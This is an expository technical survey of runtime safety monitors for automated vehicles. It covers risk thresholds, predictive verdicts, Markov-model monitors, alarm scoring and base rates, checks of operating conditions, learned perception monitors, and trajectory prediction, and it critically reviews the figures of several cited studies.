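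An alarm is useful only if it comes while a violation is probable enough to justify a response and the fallback can still prevent it. Waiting until the violation is inevitable avoids needless stops, but by then the car is in an inevitable collision state and no alarm can prevent the crash.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the probability that the system will violate its specification within a given number of steps. This definition weights each continuation by its probability, so impossible continuations don't add to the risk. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. With a threshold of zero, it raises an alarm whenever a violation is possible within those steps.

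A simple way to choose the threshold is to compare costs. If the fallback always prevents the violation, an alarm is worthwhile when

$$p \cdot L > c, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{c}{L}$$

where $p$ is the risk, $L$ is the cost of a violation and $c$ is the cost of the fallback. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 0.01%. If a van close behind makes the stop ten times as costly, the threshold rises to 0.1%.

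A violation with a risk of 100% can still be avoidable, because the risk is calculated as if the fallback will not intervene. Suppose the driving system has failed to detect a parked car and will hold its course. A collision is certain with the monitor off, but the fallback may still prevent it by braking. The violation is inevitable only if the fallback cannot prevent it either.

### Verdicts with and without a model

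Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks programs while they run. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed three verdicts that a monitor can give on an unfinished run. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the specification, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

For the specification "never touch the parked car", the verdict is inconclusive while the moving car has not touched the parked one, because contact is still possible but not certain. The verdict can never become "true" during the trip, and it becomes "false" only on contact. A monitor without a model of the moving car has to treat every sequence of events as a possible continuation. Even when the car is one metre from the parked car and travelling at 30 m/s, the monitor has to allow for it stopping instantly.

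Zhang, Leucker and Dong addressed this with predictive semantics, in which the monitor considers only continuations that are consistent with a model of the system. The verdict can then become "false" before the violation occurs, and how much earlier depends on what the model contains.

Suppose the model contains only the car's physical limits, and the car can brake at 6 m/s² but has no room to steer around the parked car. At 30 m/s, the verdict becomes "false" just under 75 metres from the parked car, almost 2.5 seconds before the moving car would reach it at constant speed. The verdict comes before the crash but can't help prevent it, because the model already includes the hardest braking available.

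Now suppose the model also includes the driving system, which will not brake at all if it has not begun to brake 120 metres from the parked car. If it has not begun by then, the verdict becomes "false", four seconds before contact. This early "false" is useful because it reflects only what the main driving system will do. The fallback is outside the model and needs only three seconds, so it can still stop the car.

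### One observation trace, several situations

The examples so far have assumed that the monitor has complete information about the situation, but its sensors may not provide it. In Cluitmans's simulations, the monitor receives the rate at which the distance to the other car changes, but not either car's speed. A closing rate of 10 m/s could mean that the monitored car is approaching a parked car at 10 m/s, or that it is travelling at 6 m/s while the other car reverses towards it at 4 m/s. Stopping the monitored car would be enough in the first situation but perhaps not in the second. The simulations avoid this ambiguity because the other car is always parked.

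A trace is inside the behavioural ODD only if every real situation that fits it is safe for the next $d$ steps, so one dangerous explanation, however unlikely, is enough to require an alarm. Seshia and colleagues describe how engineers also choose how to handle hidden information when they prepare training examples, since two identical observation traces may have different outcomes. The engineers can mark both as unsafe if either led to a violation, which corresponds to an alarm for possible violations, or they can average numerical measures of how close each run came to violating the specification.

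*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) shows how much the cautious and the probabilistic answers can differ. In its example, an aircraft is about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway, and an imperfect sensor reports the vehicle's position. The dangerous state is the one where the aircraft is in its final zone and the vehicle is in the middle of its three positions. After three particular reports, this state is still possible, but given probabilities for the sensor errors and a fixed pattern of movement for the vehicle, its probability is only 0.0001.

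Their general method uses a Markov decision process, a model in which a system moves from state to state in steps. Some of the moves are random, with known probabilities. Others depend on choices for which nobody has a reliable probability, such as what another driver will do. A rule for making these choices is known as a scheduler. Each state $s$ has a risk $r(s)$, such as the probability of a crash within the next ten steps, but the monitor sees only observations that depend on the state. In simplified notation, the risk after an observation trace $\sigma$ is

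$$R(\sigma) = \max_{\kappa} \sum_{s} \Pr\nolimits_{\kappa}(s \mid \sigma)\, r(s)$$

The monitor uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each current state, given the observations and a scheduler $\kappa$. It weights each state's risk by that probability and adds up the results. It raises an alarm if the highest total over all schedulers exceeds the threshold.

In an invented example with two states, a car in fog approaches a parked car with a driver inside. The lane is either clear or blocked because the parked car sticks out into it. It is blocked in 200 of 2,000 such approaches. A sensor reports "clear" in 90% of cases when the lane is clear and in 20% of cases when it is blocked. The risk of contact within the horizon is 90% if the lane is blocked and 1% if it is clear.

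The sensor reports "clear" twice. Between the reports, the other driver may stay put or start to pull out. If they start to, a clear lane becomes blocked half the time. The table shows how many approaches remain consistent with the reports.

| Information so far | Lane blocked | Lane clear | Probability that the lane is blocked | Risk of contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 200 | 1,800 | 10.0% | 9.9% |
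| One "clear" report | 40 | 1,620 | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Two "clear" reports, driver stays put | 8 | 1,458 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Two "clear" reports, driver starts to pull out | 170 | 729 | 18.9% | 17.8% |

The monitor has no data on what the driver did, so it uses the higher estimate, 17.8%. With a threshold of 10%, it raises an alarm even though both reports were "clear". If its designers had assumed that the driver would stay put, the same sensor data would have produced an estimate of 1.5% and no alarm.

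Tracking worst-case choices also takes a lot of computation, because each possible series of choices can lead to a different set of probabilities for the current state. Junges and colleagues prove that for some models with $2n + 1$ states, the monitor has to keep $2^n$ such sets, which is more than a million for a model with 41 states. Discarding small probabilities is unsafe, because a later observation can make a discarded state the only one that fits. They therefore give another algorithm, which builds a larger model covering the whole trace. This algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its memory use grows with the length of the trace.

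Skurka and colleagues use a less extreme form of caution, in which the model gives each transition a range of probabilities and the monitor takes the highest risk that the ranges allow. If the designers of the foggy-road monitor knew that the driver starts to pull out at most 5% of the time, the highest risk after two "clear" reports would be about 2.0% instead of 17.8%. Using this lower figure is much less disruptive, but it is valid only if the 5% limit is correct.

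The definitions also include an ideal monitor, whose risk estimates have the smallest average squared error possible with the available observations. A cautious monitor never gives a lower estimate than the ideal one. Even the ideal monitor makes mistakes, because it cannot recover information the sensors did not provide. In the foggy-road example with a driver who always stays put, the ideal estimate after two "clear" reports is 1.5%. A monitor with a 10% threshold correctly raises no alarm, but about three in 200 such approaches still end in contact.

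### Scoring alarms

Even with a clear definition of risk, two research groups can count the same alarm differently. One reason is that they may check for violations at different times. Cluitmans labels each window by whether the car violates the specification $d$ steps after the window ends, while Seshia and colleagues describe labels that cover the whole period up to the horizon. If the specification requires a gap of one metre, and the car comes too close at steps 4 to 7 but has moved away by step 10, only the second method records a violation at a horizon of ten steps.

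This difference caused a problem in Cluitmans's experiments. The simulator let colliding cars pass through each other, so a car could be in contact at one moment and clear of the other car ten steps later. The program then labelled some windows in the middle of a collision as safe. Cluitmans solved this by making the car stop instantly on contact, so it remained in violation at every later step.

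A monitor's detection rate, the share of violations it predicts, should be reported with its lead times. Suppose two monitors each predict 99% of collisions, but one raises its alarms four seconds before contact and the other half a second before. At 30 m/s, only the first leaves enough time to stop. A more informative measure counts an alarm as a success only if it comes before the latest useful alarm time.

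Cluitmans calls an alarm late if a violation occurs and the monitor did not raise an alarm $d$ steps before it. This category includes runs with no alarm, which are called missed alarms here. The definition uses a fixed number of steps rather than the time the car needs to stop. To capture failures of the fallback too, Cluitmans measures the violation rate, the share of complete runs that end in a violation while the monitor is active. A crash into the parked car counts towards this rate even if the monitor raised a correct alarm.

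A published false alarm rate is hard to interpret unless it specifies whether the researchers counted windows or runs, because the two rates can be very different. If a monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of windows, each run contains 100 windows, and errors are independent, about 63% of runs would contain at least one false alarm. In practice, neighbouring windows share most of their observations, so false alarms tend to cluster and affect fewer runs.

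### What an intervention hides

Once the car brakes in response to an alarm, nobody can tell whether the alarm was false, which especially distorts the results of a good monitor. If every alarm is correct and the fallback always prevents a violation, the record contains many alarms and no violations, just as it would if every alarm were false.

Engineers can avoid the problem by recording alarms without acting on them, but on a public road this is ethical only if someone else, such as a safety driver, is ready to prevent a crash. That person's intervention then hides the outcome in the same way. Engineers can repeat a simulation exactly only if its random events stay the same. Cluitmans's program set the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random events, only once for a whole series of scenes. An alarm that stopped the car early therefore changed every later scene. Setting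 a separate seed for each scene would have allowed a matching run with the monitor off.

Even a perfect repetition shows only one continuation. If the risk is 30%, seven out of ten alarms will not be followed by a violation, though each was justified under a 10% threshold. It is therefore fairer to judge risk estimates over many traces, by checking whether violations follow about 30% of those to which the monitor assigned a 30% risk.

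The same limitation affects tests of the behavioural ODD. One run that ends in a violation proves that the trace was outside it, but a safe run is inconclusive because another continuation might still be bad. If one continuation in a thousand is bad, a tester would need about 3,000 independent runs from the same starting point for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. Conformal prediction, a statistical method explained in a later section, bounds the error rate without requiring every continuation to be safe.

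### When violations are rare

Suppose a violation follows one window in 10,000, and a monitor raises an alarm in 99% of those windows and in 1% of the others. In a million windows, a violation follows 100, and the monitor detects 99 of them. It also raises false alarms in 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are correct, or about one in 100.

Improving detection hardly helps. Even if the monitor detected all 100 violations, only about one alarm in 100 would be correct. The false alarm rate has a much greater effect. The following figures assume ten windows per second and the same 99% detection rate.

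| False alarm rate per window | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 49.8% |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | 90.8% |

The example assumes a high violation rate, which raises the share of correct alarms. One violation in 10,000 windows is more than three an hour, and no car that collided that often would be allowed on the road. For rarer violations, the share of correct alarms is even lower. Clustering reduces the number of separate interruptions, but not the proportion of windows in which the alarm is wrong.

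Seshia and colleagues warn that people tend to disregard a monitor that raises too many alarms, so they recommend accepting some missed violations.

The proportion of violations in a test also affects how good a monitor appears. If half the test windows led to a violation, 99% of the alarms from the monitor above would be correct. On the road described above, with the same error rates, about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

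## Engineering analyses: why operating conditions are hard to check while driving

A monitor can check a written ODD only if the car can measure the conditions it lists. On the foggy road, the condition is visibility of at least 100 metres, but a car has no instrument that measures visibility directly. It has to infer visibility from its cameras and other sensors, which the fog also affects.

### A written ODD, condition by condition

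The British standard BSI PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) list attributes of roads, weather and traffic that manufacturers can use to write an ODD. Both call this list an ODD taxonomy. Shakeri considers the name wrong because the list describes the surroundings any vehicle might meet, while an ODD belongs to one particular system. The following invented ODD for a motorway system uses such attributes.

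| Condition in the ODD | What the car can use | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways only | Satellite position and a map | Whether the car is on the motorway or a service road beside it |
| No heavy rain | A rain sensor on the windscreen | Where "heavy" begins |
| Visibility of at least 100 m | The distance at which sensors detect objects | Visibility where there is nothing to detect |
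| No glare | The sun's position, overexposed parts of the image | Reflections from a wet road around the next bend |
| Friction coefficient of at least 0.45 | Rainfall, wheel slip during braking | Grip on the road ahead |
| At most 30 vehicles per kilometre of lane | A count of nearby vehicles | Vehicles behind a lorry |
| No temporary roadworks | Map updates, signs and cones in camera images | Works that began an hour ago |

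If the car can see only 100 metres of its lane, three vehicles mean a density of 30 per kilometre and four mean 40, so missing one car behind a lorry can hide an ODD exit. If the camera software fails to recognise the cones at roadworks, the monitor receives the same data as it would on an open road.

A vehicle may have no sensor for some operating conditions. Shakeri gives the example of a car without a smoke detector. A rule against driving in smoke would have no effect in that car unless the smoke also disturbed another sensor. Shakeri also notes that even where a sensor exists, measurement methods are largely unstandardised, and engineers may treat an object on the road as a point or as something with a radius. If a traffic cone's centre is just outside the lane but its base extends into it, the lane counts as clear when the cone is treated as a point and obstructed when it is treated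 as having a radius.

### When the weather affects the sensors

Lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, loses range in rain because less of its light returns. *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier methods that estimate rainfall from lidar data or detect fog in camera images. (SOTIF, the "safety of the intended functionality", concerns hazards that arise from a system's limitations rather than from faults.) These methods infer the weather from its effect on sensor data, but other conditions can have the same effect. For example, grease on a lens blurs an image much as rain does.

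Missing detections are even harder to interpret. A monitor might estimate visibility from the most distant object the camera detects. If that object is 60 metres away, there may be fog beyond it, or the road may be empty. If fog hides a car parked at 80 metres, the monitor gets the same reading as it would on an empty road. The later section on road evidence returns to this problem with Tesla's visibility warnings.

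Yu and colleagues do not try to decide whether rain is heavy. They calculate the highest speed $v$ at which the car could still stop within its lidar range $D$, using the RSS safe distance for a stationary obstacle:

$$\frac{(v + \rho a)^2}{2 \mu g} + v\rho + \frac{1}{2}\rho^2 a = D$$

As before, $\rho$ is the response time and $a$ is the greatest acceleration during it. $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Rain affects both $D$ and $\mu$. The researchers estimate friction from the depth of water on the road, which they calculate from the rainfall and the length and slope of the drainage path. Their friction coefficient is 0.61 without standing water and approaches 0.4 as the water deepens.

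The following speeds assume a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of up to 2 m/s².

| Lidar range | Highest speed, friction 0.61 | Highest speed, friction 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 30.8 m/s | 26.6 m/s |
| 60 m | 23.0 m/s | 20.0 m/s |

At 22 m/s, the car could stop in time with either the shorter range or the poorer grip, but not with both. An ODD whose limits for the two conditions were set independently would allow both at once. Its author would have to rule out the combination explicitly, or set each limit as if the other condition were at its worst.

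The method improves on speed limits based on human eyesight, but it needs a rainfall measurement and earlier tests of how the particular lidar performs in rain. It would also miss ice and oil, because the friction formula covers only water. Yu and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulation.

### Vague limits and uncertain measurements

Engineers can replace a word such as "heavy" with a number. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after the driver gets out. Following an industry guide, it classes rain as light below 2.5 mm an hour, moderate up to 7.7 mm and heavy above that. It grades fog by visibility, and the worst of its five grades covers visibility below 60 metres.

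A numerical limit makes a written operating condition clear but also creates a sharp boundary. Rainfall of 7.6 mm an hour counts as moderate and 7.8 mm as heavy, although the difference doesn't affect driving. If the readings fluctuate around the limit, the alarm will switch on and off. Designers can prevent this by allowing automated driving to resume only when rainfall is well below the limit.

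Measurement errors create a further problem. Suppose a monitor estimates visibility at 105 metres, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 metres. Without other information, there is a 31% chance that the true visibility is below the ODD's limit of 100 metres. If the designers want to be 95% sure that the car is inside its ODD, they must require an estimate of at least 116 metres. The car will then sometimes stop in conditions it was designed to handle.

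Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities, to combine the measured conditions with uncertainty about the object detector and its data. The network estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and gives a variance for that estimate. An estimate of 90% with a large variance deserves more caution than the same estimate with a small one.

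They also learned combined limits from simulated drives, using a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests. Under one rule, for certain values of light, sun angle and fog, the car is inside its ODD at speeds up to 43.79 km/h. But the published rules conflict, because one excludes all higher speeds in these conditions while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain value is at most 1.84. With more rain at those speeds, the rules allow fog values up to 2,615 and exclude anything higher. If the fog value is visibility in metres, as in the paper's list of limits, the car may drive in thicker fog but not in clearer air. Limits learned from data therefore need an engineer's review before a monitor uses them.

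### What the list leaves out

Manufacturers can often state a range for each attribute, but specifying how the attributes affect one another is much harder. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give the example of a car's smallest turning radius, which depends on its speed. They consider it almost impossible to define some relationships beforehand, such as those that depend on the weather.

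The written limits may also differ from the conditions in the training data. In an aviation experiment on detecting runways in camera images, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* found that only 7,868 of 12,212 training images, or 64%, met the written ODD, and the researchers removed the rest before training. It is more dangerous when the ODD permits conditions that the training data lacks. If an ODD permits snow at dusk but hardly any training images show it, a monitor that checks only the written conditions will raise no alarm while the detector works on unfamiliar images.

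The monitor has no ground truth for the road, so if the detector misses a car in the snow and no other sensor detects it, the monitor has no evidence of the error.

### Restricting the ODD after a fault

Even a complete list may no longer apply after part of the car fails. In 2018, Colwell and colleagues proposed that an automated vehicle restrict its ODD while driving. Shakeri describes the idea as identifying parts of the ODD that still apply when the system works in a degraded mode.

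Suppose a fault reduces the lidar range from 100 to 60 metres on a dry road. By the calculation above, the highest safe speed falls from 30.8 to 23.0 m/s. A car travelling at 28 m/s leaves its ODD at that moment, although neither the road nor the weather has changed. Slowing to 23.0 m/s would bring it back inside, so slowing down may be a better fallback than an immediate stop.

When a component fails, the monitor first has to detect the fault, and the designers need to know which operating conditions remain acceptable. Ten components that can each work or fail produce 1,024 combinations. Designers could group similar combinations, but each group would need limits strict enough for its worst combination.

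### Training a monitor on degraded images

Engineers can avoid the lack of a true record by creating bad conditions themselves. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, started with 4,110 images of German speed-limit signs. To simulate haze, they mixed every pixel $x$ with a haze colour $C$:

$$x' = (1 - \varepsilon)x + \varepsilon C$$

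With $\varepsilon = 0$ the image is unchanged, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ only the haze colour remains. The researchers also blurred the images, as rain or grease on a lens might. Combining five levels of haze with five of blur gave 25 sets, totalling 102,750 images.

The researchers then tested an existing sign classifier, which had read 98% of the original images correctly, on each set. On 15 of the degraded sets its accuracy was at least 70%, which they treated as good enough for normal driving. On seven it was between 40% and 70%, where the car would have to slow down, and on three it was below 40%, where it would have to stop or hand over to a person. They trained a neural network to predict which of these three categories each image belonged to from the image alone, and it was right for 92% of the test images.

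A monitor that always predicted normal driving would have been right 60% of the time, because 15 of the 25 sets had that label. Each label applied to a whole set, so the 92% measures how well the monitor recognised the level of haze and blur, not how often it detected that the classifier had misread a particular sign. The researchers also shuffled the images before dividing them into training and test data, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both.

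This approach handles combinations of haze and blur well because the monitor learns their joint effect and does not have to identify their cause. But the haze was uniform across each image, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Vardal and colleagues say they need to test more realistic examples.

### Fuzzy rules from a driving case study

A neural network's alarms come with no explanation, so Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained a monitor whose rules people can read. They used images from real drives, labelled with the weather, type of road and time of day, and calculated measures such as brightness and contrast from each image. They ran an object detector on 6,127 images and recorded where it missed an object. A learning program then grouped the images by their conditions and gave each group a typical example,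 called a prototype.

The groups are fuzzy, which means that an image can belong to one to a greater or lesser degree. For conditions $\mathbf{o}$, a prototype $\mathbf{p}$ and a spread $\sigma$, the degree of membership is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \lVert \mathbf{o} - \mathbf{p} \rVert^2 / \sigma^2}$$

Membership is 1 at the prototype and one half at a distance of $\sigma$ from it.

The program found ten groups and linked two to unreliable detection, both on city streets, one on clear nights and the other on overcast days. Salvi and colleagues used the other eight to write an ODD in the ISO 34503 format and listed these two as exclusions. The night-time exclusion applies when brightness is 18.167, contrast is 2.18 and clearness is 0.12. Read literally, it rules out only that exact combination of values, so it is unclear whether the car may drive when brightness is 19.

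This ODD covered 87% of another 2,626 images. On those, the researchers tested whether a monitor could catch the detector's remaining errors. They counted a miss as hazardous only if it could cause a crash with a stopped car ahead. The results here are per 1,000 images.

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught | Other images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 5.0 | 32 |
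| Decision tree | 1.1 | 3.8 | 396 |
| Neural network | 4.8 | 0.9 | 769 |
| Random choice | 1.5 | 2.3 | 431 |

The fuzzy monitor seldom interrupted the detector, but it caught none of the detector's hazardous misses. The neural network caught most of them but needlessly rejected more than three quarters of all images, so it would also be unusable in a car. Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor improves safety while keeping the detector available, but this test supports only the availability claim.

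They attribute the lack of improvement to the ODD, which had already excluded the worst conditions. In a wider test that counted every miss, however, the detector still failed on about 41% of images within the ODD, and the fuzzy monitor caught only about 4% of those failures. The comparison between monitors is also doubtful. Caught and uncaught misses should add up to the same total in each row, because the monitor does not change the detector's output, but the totals range from 3.8 to 5.7. The whole test had only about ten hazardous misses, so a few images could change the ranking.

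### Deriving the conditions from data

Instead of starting with a written list, Christensen and colleagues derive the ODD from recorded conditions. Each record, such as a speed together with a visibility, becomes the centre of a small region. Its affinity $\alpha_i$ is 1 at the centre and falls towards zero with distance. The combined affinity of any new set of conditions $x$ is

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

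where $N$ is the number of records. If two records each give an affinity of 0.5 and all others are far away, the result is 0.75. Conditions are inside the ODD if their affinity reaches a threshold, which the researchers chose so that no more than about 10% of normal conditions would fall outside.

Suppose a fleet of cars has driven fast in clear weather and slowly in fog. Separate limits for speed and visibility would allow the cars to drive fast in fog. Under the data-derived ODD, this combination would have a low affinity because no recorded drive resembles it. Engineers can also add examples they know are outside the ODD, and the program then shrinks the surrounding regions until those examples have a low enough affinity. Since affinity falls gradually, a monitor could issue a warning before the car reaches the threshold.

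The real-world test used two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose correct ODDs were already known, so the researchers could check the results. For the system that handles vertical movements, they used 622,110 recorded states. More than 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the ODD, but it accepted only 59% of the test states that were inside. For the system that handles horizontal movements, it accepted 46%. The records did not cover large parts of the known ODDs, and a similar monitor in a car would raise alarms in many harmless but unusual conditions.

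A more basic limitation is that common conditions are not necessarily safe. If the fleet often drove too fast in fog and happened not to crash, the method would include those conditions in the ODD. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows where data are dense rather than where driving is safe, and intend it to support expert judgement.

### Forecasting an ODD exit

Maps and weather reports can give advance notice of some ODD exits. If a map shows that the motorway ends in 600 metres, a car travelling at 30 m/s has 20 seconds' notice. A weather report may forecast rain within the hour, but seldom for a particular kilometre of road. An oil spill or a bank of fog behind a hill can come without any notice, so the monitor can respond only once a sensor detects it.

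Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, forecast the ODD conditions from the car's own measurements, typically over ten steps of half a second. In the simplest version, each condition drifts at random:

$$G_t = F_t + V_t, \qquad F_t = F_{t-1} + W_t$$

$F_t$ is the true value at step $t$ and $G_t$ is the measured value. $V_t$ is the measurement error and $W_t$ is the random change since the previous step. The car uses this model to calculate the probability that its measurements will be outside the ODD at the end of the horizon. It issues a standard warning if the probability exceeds one threshold and a critical warning if it exceeds a higher one.

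Suppose the visibility limit is 100 metres, the thresholds are 10% and 30%, and the forecast of visibility five seconds ahead has a standard deviation of eight metres. The standard warning comes when the car's current estimate falls to about 110 metres, and the critical warning at about 104. If visibility is falling by one metre a second, the driver gets the warnings about ten and four seconds before the ODD exit.

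The simple model works poorly in thickening fog because it predicts that visibility will most likely stay the same. The probability of an exit remains below 50% until the estimate reaches the limit, so a threshold of 60% would give no advance warning. A model that included the trend would predict that visibility will fall by another five metres within the horizon. It would therefore give the critical warning at about 109 metres, five seconds earlier.

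For sudden changes, Ríos Insua and colleagues add a warning when a measurement is very unlikely under the previous forecast. This would alert a driver who has just entered a fog bank, but it gives no lead time before the car leaves its operating conditions.

They tested their approach in a simple simulation of a single-lane road divided into cells, some of which contain a rock or a puddle. The car can detect a puddle only one cell ahead, so it learns how often one puddle follows another. The true chance of a puddle is 40% after a cell with a puddle and 5% after a clear cell. With an alarm threshold of 25%, a puddle in the next cell is normally enough to trigger an alarm about the cell after it. The car may then hand control to the driver.

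In 1,000 simulated trips, every crash happened while a distracted driver was in control. Crashes and skids became much rarer when the researchers raised the alarm thresholds and let the car take back control sooner. The simulation's probabilities were invented, so these results are weak evidence about real drivers, but they show that an accurate forecast can lead to harm if the car hands control to a driver who is not ready.

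### Monitoring performance instead of conditions

Because conditions are so hard to check, one alternative may be to monitor how well the system is working instead. Fog matters because the car may fail to detect something, so if the detector still works in fog, there is no reason to stop. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* compares ODD monitoring with two other kinds. Out-of-distribution monitors check for inputs that differ from the training data. Out-of-model-scope monitors, which are the closest of the three to monitoring performance, check for signs of failure in the model itself, such as low confidence or unusual internal values.

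The researchers tested all three monitors on another aviation task, using 2,212 synthetic images of runways. The detector was wrong on 20% of the images. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, the input monitor checked properties such as brightness, and the model monitor compared the detector's internal values with those from correct detections.

| Monitor | Detector errors caught | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images | Alarms that were right |
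|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 16% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Model behaviour | 20% | 7% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 31% | 24% |

Random alarms would have been right 20% of the time, so checking conditions or inputs identified errors hardly better than chance. The model monitor did clearly better, which supports monitoring performance. The three monitors mostly caught different errors, but together they rejected so many correct results that the researchers consider the system's availability too low for safety-critical use.

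The model monitor did much worse when the researchers damaged the images. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the model monitor caught only about 6% of these errors. The model monitor depends on values inside the detector, which the noise also disturbs. The input monitor rejected every image. In the heaviest simulated fog, the input monitor caught 96% of the errors, but it also rejected correct results on two thirds of all images. The written ODD also excluded fog, but the ODD monitor had no weather data to detect it with.

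Each monitor has different limits. If the detector missed the parked car on a clear evening, a monitor of written conditions would raise no alarm, and an input monitor might not either if the scene looked much like the training images. A model monitor that examines the internal values for each detected object would have no values to examine for that car. It also has to wait for the detector to process an image, whereas a visibility monitor can warn while fog is still thickening and the detector is working well.

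## Predictions with a mathematical guarantee

To warn of a violation before it happens, a monitor has to predict where the car and surrounding traffic will be in the next few seconds. Some prediction methods come with a proof that the error stays within a limit. Each proof depends on an assumption, such as how hard other drivers can brake or how closely a trip resembles earlier ones, and a car can rarely check that assumption on the road.

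### Extending the current motion

The simplest prediction is time-to-collision, the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. It assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and direction, which works well when the obstacle is a parked car on a straight road.

Time-to-collision works badly when the car ahead starts to brake. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 6 m/s². Half a second later the gap is 29.25 metres and is closing at 3 m/s, so the time-to-collision is almost ten seconds. But if the front car keeps braking and the rear car keeps its speed, they will collide in 2.7 seconds. Time-to-collision can also cause false alarms on bends, where a predicted path that is a straight line soon leaves the road.

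Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, added acceleration and higher derivatives to the calculation. Their monitor has no model of the car and estimates the derivatives from its latest observations. If $x_0$ is the newest value, $x_{-1}$ the one before it and $\tau$ the time between them, the estimates are

$$\nabla x_0 = \frac{x_0 - x_{-1}}{\tau}, \qquad \nabla^2 x_0 = \frac{\nabla x_0 - \nabla x_{-1}}{\tau}$$

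and so on, with one more observation for each further derivative. The monitor then predicts the value $s$ seconds ahead with a Taylor polynomial of degree $l$:

$$\hat{x}(s) = x_0 + \nabla x_0\, s + \frac{\nabla^2 x_0}{2}\, s^2 + \dots + \frac{\nabla^l x_0}{l!}\, s^l$$

Time-to-collision is the case $l = 1$. In the braking example, a monitor with $l = 2$ that measures the gap every tenth of a second estimates a closing speed of 2.7 m/s and a closing acceleration of 6 m/s². It predicts contact in 2.7 seconds, within 0.05 seconds of the correct time.

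Henzinger and colleagues prove that the prediction error $m$ steps ahead is of the order of $(m\tau)^{l+1} + \tau$. The term $(m\tau)^{l+1}$ comes from the derivatives that the polynomial omits, and $\tau$ comes from estimating the others. Expressing the bound in metres requires a limit on the first omitted derivative. For time-to-collision, this derivative is the acceleration. If the two cars' relative acceleration can reach 10 m/s², the omitted part can be as large as 1.25 metres after half a second and 45 metres after three seconds. The bound is therefore informative over short horizons, but not over the three seconds that a car travelling at 30 m/s needs to stop.

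The method also treats every observation as exact. If observations are a hundredth of a second apart, an error of 5 centimetres in the newest position changes the estimated acceleration by 500 m/s². A real car would have to smooth its measurements first, which takes time.

The researchers tested the monitor on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car, which they counted as unsafe within half a metre of the track's edge. Some of its controllers followed a planned path, and others steered towards the most open space, which made the car's movements less smooth. The table gives the share of violations that each monitor predicted and its false alarms as a share of safe observations.

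| Controller | Horizon | Violations predicted, Taylor | Violations predicted, time-to-collision | False alarms, Taylor | False alarms, time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.5 s | 99.9% | 95.4% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Planned path | 1.0 s | 99.1% | 87.0% | 9.9% | 23.6% |
| Open space | 0.5 s | 99.3% | 80.8% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Open space | 1.0 s | 99.7% | 91.1% | 26.2% | 19.8% |

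On planned paths, the Taylor monitor was better than straight-line prediction in every respect. With the jerkier controllers, it still missed fewer violations but raised more false alarms. Straight-line prediction was also slightly more accurate there when predicting more than about 0.8 seconds ahead. At 100 observations a second, even the lowest false alarm rate, 1.4%, means more than one false alarm a second on average.

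In a second simulation, an F-16 fighter aircraft had to stay within a range of altitudes. Neither monitor missed a violation. In 33.75 million observations, the Taylor monitor raised 20,309 false alarms and the time-to-collision monitor raised 298,477. The published error rates for the aircraft do not match these counts. Each prediction took at most about two milliseconds, so computing time is not an obstacle.

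### Enclosing every possible future

Reachability analysis computes, step by step, the set of all future states that the model allows, as in the time-to-react calculation described earlier. Here the set must also cover whatever the other drivers might do and every starting state that fits the latest measurements. The exact sets have complicated shapes, so the program encloses them in slightly larger, simpler shapes, such as boxes. If no state in these enclosures violates the specification, no violation can occur within the horizon, as long as the model covers everything that happens.

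The enclosure widens because the program has to allow for every possible choice at every step. Suppose another car can accelerate or brake at up to 6 m/s². It could be 3 metres ahead of or behind its constant-speed position after one second, 12 metres after two and 27 metres after three. An error of 0.5 m/s in its measured speed adds another 1.5 metres after three seconds. The surplus space in each box also carries over into every later box.

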